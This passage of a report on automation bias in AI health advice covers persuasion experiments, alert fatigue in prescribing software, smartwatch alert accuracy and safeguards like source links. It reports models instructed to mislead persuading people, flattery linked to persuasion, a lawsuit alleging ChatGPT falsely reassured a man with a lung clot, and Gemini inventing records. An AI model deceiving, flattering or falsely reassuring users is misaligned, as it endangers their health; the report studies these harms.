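Language models express their advice in fluent prose and can answer objections. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when its answers were wrong. This is evidence that the older findings also apply to chatbots, but it does not show that chatbots are worse than earlier systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that none of the studies it covers directly tested whether a model's confident language increases automation bias.

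*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a recent paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, which argues that clinicians' reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add up instead of cancelling out. In principle, either could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor would be wrong in 20% of cases and a chatbot, independently, in 10%. If each always caught the other's mistakes, the final decision would be wrong only when both were wrong, in 2% of cases. If neither caught any, and a mistake by either was enough to make the decision wrong, it would be wrong in 28% of cases.

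Correct alerts removed most of the medical students' own errors, but wrong alerts added new ones. Whether errors mostly cancel or add up therefore depends on how often the system is right and how well people can tell when it isn't.

When people consult a chatbot, an error by either party can also cause the other to make one. Someone who is sure that their chest pain is a pulled muscle may ask which stretches would help, without mentioning that they also feel breathless. The model may then recommend stretches, which the user will take as confirmation. Giving the model the user's medical record could help by adding a fact that the user left out, such as a previous blood clot. But if the record contains the same mistake, the model will seem to confirm it independently.

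*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) describes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A pastor from Florida says that ChatGPT repeatedly described his symptoms as harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025, after getting worse for several weeks, he entered intensive care with a severe blood clot in the lung. These are one side's claims, and the events took place before ChatGPT could connect to medical records. If the claims are true, his reluctance to go to hospital and ChatGPT's reassurance together put him at greater risk than either would have alone.

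### Learning whether to trust a chatbot

People who use an assistant for months might learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn this over a short series of conversations. The experiments did not involve health questions or treatment choices.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer to choose from. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size.

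Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often it changed the participant's mind.

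Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's confidence before the fifth conversation | Model always right before | Model right half the time | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
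| 2 (128 students) | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults) | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 is the most useful for measuring over-reliance. Its last question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so anyone who followed the model's wrong advice gave up a correct answer they felt sure of. The researchers assigned feedback at random, so differences between groups of students can't explain the result.

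Among participants who received feedback, 21% gave up their correct answer to follow a model that had already been wrong four times, compared with 48% of those who received none. Participants without feedback did not learn which model to trust. 38% of them gave up their correct answer to follow the model with a perfect record, and the difference from 48% could easily be due to chance.

The 67% is the share of people who, with feedback, gave up a correct answer to follow a model that had always been right before. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but seems to have made them more likely to follow the good adviser's first mistake. A good health assistant is more like the good one, since most of its answers are right and a few are wrong.

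Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% of them followed the model even though it had been wrong four times, compared with about 40% expected to switch by chance. This group still reported low trust in the model afterwards, rating their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

### Why the model was so persuasive

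In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message, supposedly from an AI assistant, stating which answer was correct. On the last question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This suggests that a chatbot could make a false health reading more convincing than the number alone would be, although Jones and colleagues did not test readings about the participants themselves.

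The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A perfect record then helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the humans. In the last conversation, human advisers who had always been right persuaded 51%, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time.

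One possible reason is that people often explained correct answers badly. One human adviser wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Feedback then showed that the adviser had been right, but the explanation gave little reason to trust them again. Language models gave fluent explanations whether their answers were right or wrong.

Participants noticed some of the model's mistakes. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, they were less willing to change their minds in the early conversations when the model argued for wrong answers (53%, against 83% for right ones). But they were just as willing to follow it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

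Flattery in the model's opening message was associated with more persuasion, even after the researchers controlled for what the participant had written first. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the additional persuasion. But an assistant with personal data has more to praise, such as a user's step count or improved cholesterol.

These rates probably do not apply directly to ordinary chatbots. The researchers told the models to mislead people when necessary, while most real errors are accidental. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations in one sitting. Most were students at one US university. Someone deciding whether to take a drug has far more at stake and may think harder. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that advice-seekers reported following a chatbot about as often when the stakes were high as when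 they were low.

### Why health advice seldom gives quick feedback

In these experiments, feedback arrived within minutes and left no doubt about which answer was right. Health advice rarely comes with such feedback. People usually ask because they do not know the answer, so they find it hard to spot a mistake. The results of following the advice may take months or years to appear, as with a diet meant to prevent heart disease. Even then, many other things will have affected the outcome.

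Many minor illnesses also get better without treatment. If a chatbot recommends a useless remedy for a sore throat and the throat is better by Friday, the user may credit the advice. A user who stays at home with a serious condition may feel no worse for days and grow more confident each day that staying at home was right.

People who follow advice to avoid something safe may never learn that the advice was wrong. When the assistant wrongly told Ruth to avoid ibuprofen, she could take paracetamol and find that her back improved, without learning that ibuprofen would have been fine. The medical students who withheld a safe drug made the same kind of error, and in a clinic they might never have found out.

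Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one wrong answer in 50 causes harm that the user notices and traces back to the advice. A user who followed 34 wrong answers would have about an even chance of noticing no problem (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). An assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would give about 680 answers before making those 34 errors. After that many mostly correct answers, most people would conclude from experience that the assistant was very reliable, but they would have learned little about its mistakes.

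Clinicians get more feedback than patients because they see many cases and can follow up test results. But they may not hear about a patient who recovered elsewhere or never came back, so their experience with a chatbot could be misleading too, especially for uncommon errors.

### Experience, workload and confidence

Experience protects people only partly. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study gave a correct rating more often than the others, but still less than half the time. In Goddard's experiment, less experienced doctors changed their answers more often after advice, but did not make significantly more of the harmful changes. The experiment had only 26 doctors and few such changes, so it could have missed a real difference.

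People may monitor a system less well as they become familiar with it, as happened in a study described in Goddard's review. A patient who talks to the same assistant every day becomes familiar with it without gaining medical knowledge.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for a typical difference between people in this trait. This may be because even someone who knows the field has to work through a fluent argument to resist it.

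The evidence on whether busy people check advice less is mixed. Some studies in Goddard's review link heavy workloads to more reliance on automation, while another found that harder tasks made people look at the data more closely. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students while they were prescribing and gave them longer lists of drugs, and neither changed their automation bias. The longer lists did not make students miss significantly more errors when they worked without decision support, so they may not have been much harder. The interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned, and the experiment was less demanding than a night shift on a hospital ward.

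People's confidence in their own answer has a clearer effect. Doctors in one study that Goddard reviewed accepted computer advice more readily when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it.

Confidence also helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. When participants were 50% confident, the model was about as persuasive arguing for a wrong answer as for a right one. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for a right answer. Almost all of this difference came from people who were confident and correct, and so resisted the wrong answer.

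However, confidence protects people only if they are right. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong, so the figure would be lower for everyday facts. A patient equally sure of a mistaken belief may reject a chatbot's correction, or welcome a wrong answer that agrees with that belief.

None of these studies gave clinicians and patients the same wrong advice, so the studies can't show which group relies more on wrong advice. Clinicians know more medicine and can look up a drug in a reference they understand. Patients can catch checkable errors that a doctor reading the same record would miss, but they are less protected against errors of interpretation.

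Age may matter too. In one study that Goddard reviewed, older participants made more errors when using a medication system, but Goddard's own experiment found no significant link between age and changing an answer. Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question whether older and younger people differ in how much they overtrust medical AI.

### From wrong advice to wrong personal advice

The alerts, ECG readings and mammogram ratings in the clinical experiments resemble personalised advice in that each concerned a particular patient. But the professionals and students making the decisions were looking at someone else's data, and none of them received general advice for comparison.

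The rate at which people follow wrong advice also varies too much to use a single figure for the second factor in the harm calculation. In the last conversations with a language model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the rate ranged from 21% among people who were sure of their answer and knew the model's bad record to 96% among people who were unsure and had seen the model give four correct answers. A user who asks about an unfamiliar test result after months of good answers is more like the second group.

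Personal data could push people towards that end of the range by giving an assistant a track record within a single answer. Suppose the assistant correctly mentions Ruth's knee surgery, the date of her blood clot and the name of her hospital, all of which she can check from memory. If it then misreads the trend in her kidney function, she may trust that statement just as much, although interpreting a trend is much harder than copying facts. The experiments did not test this, but the 67% result suggests that a few confirmed answers can be enough to make people give up a correct belief.

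Personal errors can also give immediate feedback, as when the assistant wrongly says that Ruth takes apixaban. She is more certain of the mistake than the participants who sensed that a physics argument was wrong, so she may be more likely to doubt the assistant's other advice. Or she may treat it as a single mistake, as those participants did, and correct the name of the drug but follow the rest of the answer.

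## Patient-specific alerts and alert fatigue

If Ruth's assistant mentioned apixaban every time she asked about a painkiller, she would probably learn to skip its warnings, including any important ones. Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem from prescribing software that checks orders against the patient's record and interrupts the doctor when it detects a possible danger.

Most studies of these alerts examine whether someone heeds or dismisses a warning, which is the last step in the spread of an error. One large trial tested personalisation directly by showing some doctors the patient's own test results in the warning, but it did not test warnings shown to patients.

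### How an alert starts and why doctors dismiss it

When a doctor orders a drug, the software looks it up in a database of drug hazards. It then compares the order with the patient's other drugs and, in some systems, with allergies, weight or test results. If a rule matches, the software shows an alert, and the doctor must change the order, cancel it or override the alert. The simplest interaction rule uses only two drug names, so it produces an alert for every patient who takes both, even if one is a cream that barely enters the blood.

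*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) reports that after a university hospital in Rotterdam introduced such software, doctors complained that too many alerts were useless and admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In one study, however, they overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. Clinicians overrode alerts mainly because so many were trivial, irrelevant or repeated. In two of the studies, more than a third of the alerts were false alarms.

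Clinicians still override most drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pools 16 articles and puts the average at 90%. Rates differ so much between studies that neither average would predict the rate at a particular hospital.

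Doctors also spend very little time on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is less than five seconds per alert on average, which is too short to check a patient's kidney function.

### When an override is right

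A doctor may have good reason to override an alert. The patient may have taken the flagged drugs together safely for years, or the doctor may plan to use blood tests to watch for side effects. In one study that van der Sijs describes, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Across three studies, harm followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides, and most of the harm that reviewers assessed was not preventable.

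Some overrides show that the alert worked. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, but their most common reason was that they planned to recheck the blood pressure.

Making alerts harder to override can cause harm too. One hospital system made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, this delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

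An override rate can't measure harm. Suppose two hospitals each produce 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and doctors at both override 900, a rate of 90%. At one hospital the 100 alerts they heed include all 50 that matter, and at the other they include none. Real hospitals may differ almost as much, since O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

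Few studies have measured whether alerts make patients safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed a prescription, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds ratio for harm was 0.86 (95% interval 0.56 to 1.34), which is compatible with a large reduction, no effect or an increase.

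### Repeated alerts and workload

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the important ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. The researchers analysed almost 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were drug alerts.

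Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms (for example, 14% instead of 20%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The acceptance rate did not clearly vary with a clinician's number of patients or visits.

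For a typical clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Fatigue could explain this, or they may have considered the risk properly the first time and seen no reason to change their minds.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and an earlier study they cite found that response rates to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

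The evidence for overload has weaknesses too. The study compared clinicians who had different patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. And clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, so their acceptance rates for those alerts could hardly fall any lower.

### Adding a patient's own results to a warning

Doctors might take an alert more seriously if it showed why the particular patient was at risk. Duke, Li and Dexter tested this in a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians, using alerts about drug combinations that can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. One group saw the standard alert, and the other saw the same alert with the patient's latest results for potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Patients counted as high-risk if either result was already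 above a set limit.

| Patients | Doctors heeded the standard alert | Doctors heeded the alert with test results |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Normal risk | 18.6% | 14.6% |

The test results made doctors more willing to dismiss the alert for patients at normal risk (p < 0.01). That may have been reasonable, since a normal potassium level is a good reason to worry less. The results did not make doctors more careful with high-risk patients, and the small difference in that group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

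The abnormal results did matter. Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) describes a review of the ten patients with the highest potassium who received the drugs despite the alert. Four developed excessive potassium levels, and two of them needed hospital treatment. None of the ten patients with the lowest potassium developed excessive levels.

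The trial recorded only whether doctors prescribed the combination, so it would have missed those who reduced the dose or ordered more blood tests. It also can't separate doctors who read the results and disagreed from those who never read them. If doctors close most alerts within seconds, adding a number to the message may not help much.

### Using data to decide which alerts appear

Bakker and colleagues instead tried to reduce the number of irrelevant alerts. Their trial, published in 2024, took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. The researchers listed the drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care and the low-risk ones that do not need alerts (Medical Xpress, 2024). The software then showed alerts only for the high-risk combinations.

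The units switched to the new alerts at different times, in random order, so that the researchers could compare results before and after the change. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk drug combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses of any drug, a raw drop of about a quarter. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the drop was 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%). Doctors also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024).

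Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four. The alerts were also tailored to intensive care, using the same lists for every patient. The trial therefore supports filtering alerts, but it did not test filtering them by a patient's own test results.

The two trials used patient information and medical context differently. Adding test results to an alert gives the doctor more to read without reducing the number of interruptions. Filtering reduces interruptions and makes the remaining alerts more likely to matter, without adding anything to read. This may explain why Bakker's approach worked better, though the trials involved different drugs, doctors and measures of success.

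Software can also filter alerts by patient. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) developed rules that use data in the patient's record to filter alerts for eight important interactions. When they applied the rules to past hospital data, interruptive alerts fell by more than half. This result does not show whether doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

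Some evidence suggests that alerts triggered by a patient's own data can change treatment. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts in pharmacy software that used laboratory results. With the alerts, patients received an inappropriate drug or dose in 33% of the cases checked, compared with 49% under usual care. The trial doesn't show how much the laboratory results contributed, because the comparison group received usual care and not a generic version of the alert.

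Past use of a drug can outweigh such an alert, as it often did for the medical students in the prescribing experiment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, which is low for drug alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had used such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. Past use wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the patients could explain the gap, but clinicians may well have seen trouble-free past use as better evidence than a genetic test.

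### How a wrong record silences a warning

Filtering depends on the accuracy of the record. Elena, an invented patient, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and her doctor wants to add spironolactone. Both drugs can raise potassium. Last month another hospital measured her potassium at 5.6, which is too high, but her doctor's system has only last year's result of 4.3.

A standard alert would warn the doctor about the combination. An alert with test results would also show the potassium level of 4.3, and if it included the date, the doctor might notice that the result was old and order a new test. A filter that allows the alert only when potassium is above 5.0 would show nothing, so the doctor would have no chance to question the outdated result.

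A filter can still be worth this risk. The number of patients it protects depends on how many important alerts it lets through and how many of those doctors heed:

patients protected = patients in danger × (1 − share of important alerts silenced) × share of alerts heeded

Suppose 1,000 patients are due to receive the two drugs, and 50 of them are in danger. If an alert appears for everyone and doctors heed 15% of the alerts, they will protect an average of 7.5 of the 50. Now suppose a filter removes most of the false alarms but, because of old or wrong results, also removes 10% of the alerts that matter. If doctors heed half of the remaining alerts, they will protect an average of 22.5 patients (50 × 0.9 × 0.5).

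If doctors continue to heed only 15% of alerts, they will protect 6.75 patients, fewer than without the filter. They would have to heed about 16.7% for the filter to break even, so a small rise in attention is enough to justify filtering when records are good. If bad records silenced half of the important alerts, doctors would have to heed 30% to break even.

This calculation leaves out automation bias. If doctors who trust the filter stop checking for themselves, the patients whose warnings it wrongly removed could be worse off than if the hospital had no alerts.

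Missing alerts are also harder to discover than false ones. A doctor who gets the same false alarm every day will eventually complain, but nobody sees an alert that fails to appear. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* warns that such failures can go undetected for long periods and lists changes to data codes as a common cause. For example, if a laboratory gives its potassium test a new code and nobody updates the filter, the software may find no potassium results for any patient.

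*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or through the skin. Some caused false alarms and others prevented alerts. Allergy checks can also miss an allergy that someone typed as ordinary text instead of choosing it from a list, as van der Sijs notes. Override rates cannot reveal missing alerts, because they count only the alerts that appeared. A faulty filter could lower a hospital's override rate by blocking alerts that doctors usually dismiss.

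Like a patient-specific alert system, a chatbot that personalises its advice can filter out warnings. For example, a chatbot with no record that a user takes a blood thinner might leave out the usual warning about ibuprofen.

### What a watch notification means

Wearable devices can also produce too many alerts. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. Some hospital staff deliberately disabled alarms. People who wear a smartwatch at home have no colleague to ask whether an alert is real, so they need to know how often such alerts are right.

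The Apple Watch's hypertension notification, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2025, is a useful example because its error rates are public. The watch analyses 30 days of light-sensor readings, rather than measuring blood pressure, and notifies the wearer if the readings fit a pattern that suggests high blood pressure. According to the FDA's summary (2025), 41.2% of people with hypertension receive a notification (the sensitivity) and 92.3% of people without hypertension receive none (the specificity).

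Neither figure gives the share of notifications that are true. That also depends on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the condition:

share of notifications that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Among US adults who are not aware of having high blood pressure, 14% of those under 30 and 45% of those aged 60 and over have it, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026). For the younger group, the formula gives (0.412 × 0.14) ÷ (0.412 × 0.14 + 0.077 × 0.86), or 47%. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

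| Result per 1,000 people | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| True notifications | 58 | 185 |
| False notifications | 66 | 42 |
| Share of notifications that are true | 47% | 81% |
| People with hypertension who get no notification | 82 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without a notification | 9% | 34% |

The same message is therefore more likely to be wrong than right for a 25-year-old, but right about four times out of five for a 65-year-old. Not getting a notification is less reassuring for the older person, who still has a one-in-three chance of hypertension. The Utah analysis gives the same results, except that its figure for young adults without a notification is 10%. The difference is probably due to rounding.

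These calculations use the same accuracy for every age, but the watch's accuracy varies with age. In the FDA summary, after adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times that in older people. A sensitivity of 36% and a specificity of 94% for younger people, and 52% and 86% for older people, would roughly fit those ratios. With these values, 49% of notifications would be true in the younger group and 75% in the older one, a smaller gap than before but still a large one.

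The longer someone without hypertension wears the watch, the more likely they are to receive a false notification. In a study covering six 30-day periods, specificity was 86.4%, so about 14% of people without hypertension received one, compared with about 8% in a single period. If errors in each period were independent, the figure would have been 38% (1 − 0.923⁶). The smaller rise suggests that the watch tends to misread the same people repeatedly. A second notification may therefore add little evidence to the first, and a cuff measurement would be a better check.

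False alerts can build up much faster on other devices. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* covers 3,820 older adults in Japan with high blood pressure, who used a home heart monitor for three months. The device reported possible atrial fibrillation at least once for 1,700 of them, but doctors who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in only 220. Even a very accurate device can give many people false alerts if they use it often. At a hypothetical false-alert rate of 0.5% per recording, someone who made 100 independent recordings would have a 39% chance of at least one.

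An assistant that knows the user's age and medical history could explain what a notification means for that person. But it could also mistake the absence of notifications for evidence of normal blood pressure. Japan's medical device regulator, the PMDA, reported that 1,599 of 1,942 people received no notification from the Apple feature, and 346 of those had hypertension. The watch had not collected enough data to assess 83 of the 1,599.

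## Safeguards and how to test them

A filter that uses Elena's year-old potassium result will withhold the warning her doctor needs, no matter how good its rules are. Other safeguards are meant to catch such errors in the record, in the answer, or just before the user acts.

The record-review trials below tested whether medication lists became more accurate, and did not involve AI advice. The experiments on labels, links, prompts and warnings tested how people judge answers, mostly to general questions. None of these studies varied personalisation, so a safeguard could work better or worse when an answer cites the reader's own data.

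### Reviewing the imported record

A user who deletes an outdated drug entry before asking any questions keeps that error out of the advice. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* (Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of review in six US clinics. In three of them, patients used an application called MedTrue to review a list that combined the clinic's record with pharmacy data. They could remove drugs they no longer took and add missing ones, and staff then confirmed or changed the list.

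Of the 7,342 patients who opened MedTrue, 55% removed at least one drug from their list and 8% added one. Pharmacists then interviewed 224 patients from all six clinics to find out what they were taking. Only 7.5% of patients in the MedTrue clinics had a list without discrepancies, compared with 7.6% in the other clinics. The most common discrepancy in both groups was still a listed drug that the patient had stopped taking, at about 2.5 per patient.

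Some of the patients' corrections may not have reached the record. Patients who removed drugs removed 3.6 on average, while staff who removed drugs removed 2.1. The comparison clinics also had pharmacy data and, for some patients, a questionnaire about their medications, so the two groups differed less than they might have. Recruitment problems ended the trial early. Its 95% interval for the odds of a perfect list runs from 0.38 to 2.72 times the odds in the comparison clinics, so MedTrue could have helped considerably or done harm.

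An older trial by Schnipper and colleagues had a better result. Patients reviewed their medications in an online personal health record linked to their provider's system. Unexplained discrepancies affected 42% of medications per patient, compared with 51% in the control group, according to a summary by UConn Health. *The Use and Effects of Electronic Health Tools for Patient Self-Monitoring*, a systematic review, reports a larger reduction in discrepancies that could cause severe harm, with a risk 0.31 times that in the control group (95% interval 0.10 to 0.92). Patient review may therefore remove some of the worst errors even if most lists remain imperfect.

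An assistant that lets users edit their own copy of the record doesn't have to wait for clinic staff, but nobody will notice if a user deletes a drug they should still be taking. In the Dutch hospital study *Risk factors for clinically relevant deviations in patients' medication lists*, a professional validated each list after the patient had updated it.

Users also can't correct entries they don't understand, such as a wrong laboratory code, and a review at set-up will miss errors that arrive in a later sync. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* recommends letting patients signal a mismatch whenever they notice one. OpenAI similarly asks users to tell ChatGPT when something changes. Reporting problems as they notice them may suit people better than checking a long list, because an outdated entry is easier to spot when an answer uses it.

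### Labelling dates, sources and uncertainty

Showing the date and source of each entry can help users notice errors. Ruth might overlook "apixaban" in a list of twelve drugs, but she would be more likely to notice "apixaban, prescribed in December for three months" beside advice she received in October. This works less well for copied text, which takes the new note's date.

For wearable data, the label also needs an error range. A cardio-fitness reading of 40 looks precise but could be off by about 10 points in either direction, and wearers can't tell this from the watch. *Wearing Trust* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who tracked their sleep struggled to assess how the devices produced their results.

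People may misread the label too. In *Supporting Accurate Interpretation of Self-Administered Medical Test Results for Mobile Health*, 328 adults saw hypothetical blood-test results as a number, a phrase or a simple chart. About 74% interpreted them correctly, and 41% expressed uncertainty. An error range would give people one more thing to interpret.

Admitting uncertainty does not always lower trust either. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers with an AI decision aid, found that drivers who saw estimates as ranges trusted the tool more before they used it (4.18 against 3.34). The difference was not significant in later surveys, and uneven drop-out may have affected the results. Drivers may have found a range more believable because it matched what they knew about their work.

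Labels showing a model's confidence have a different problem. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, and the wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw a label, percentage or phrase indicating high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right.

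On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants rated answers labelled high confidence 3.77 on average and those labelled low confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Such a label helps only if it is accurate, because a high-confidence label on a wrong answer makes the error slightly more believable. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label or source indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

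Eight users interviewed by Warren and colleagues also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. A label such as "Measured in March by your clinic" leaves less room for this confusion than "85% confident".

Marking passages as uncertain can make readers generally suspicious. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to different versions of AI search results. Highlighting uncertain text in orange lowered trust, even when high-confidence text was highlighted in green. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

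### Linking statements to the record

Linking each statement to its source entry would expose several of Gemini's errors. The invented mammogram had no entry to link to, and a user who opened the prescription could have caught the doubled daily dose.

However, readers may take the link itself as proof. Li and Aral gave some participants reference links that were randomly either valid or invented and broken. Both kinds raised trust by about the same amount. The effect was significant for only three of the nine search topics. Healthcare and vaccine schedules were not among those three, so the effect may be weaker for health.

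Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that adding one or five citations to a chatbot's answers raised trust, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

Trust ratings can't show whether links to sources improve decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by giving 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI system answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

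| AI's answer | Neither | Links only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what a safeguard should do. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When answers were unsupported, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

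Most of the benefit went unrealised because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Even after opening one, they usually kept the wrong answer. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI had misled them.

In these studies, links made answers more credible whether or not the linked pages were useful, and they improved decisions when the pages contained evidence against a wrong answer. A medical record often won't contain such evidence. Ruth could follow the links behind "you take apixaban" and find only entries that agree with it, even if the statement is wrong. Links also can't reveal what an answer leaves out, because there is no statement to attach them to.

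The link also has to be easy to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Users would find it easier to check an answer with the relevant line of the record beside it than to open a 40-page export.

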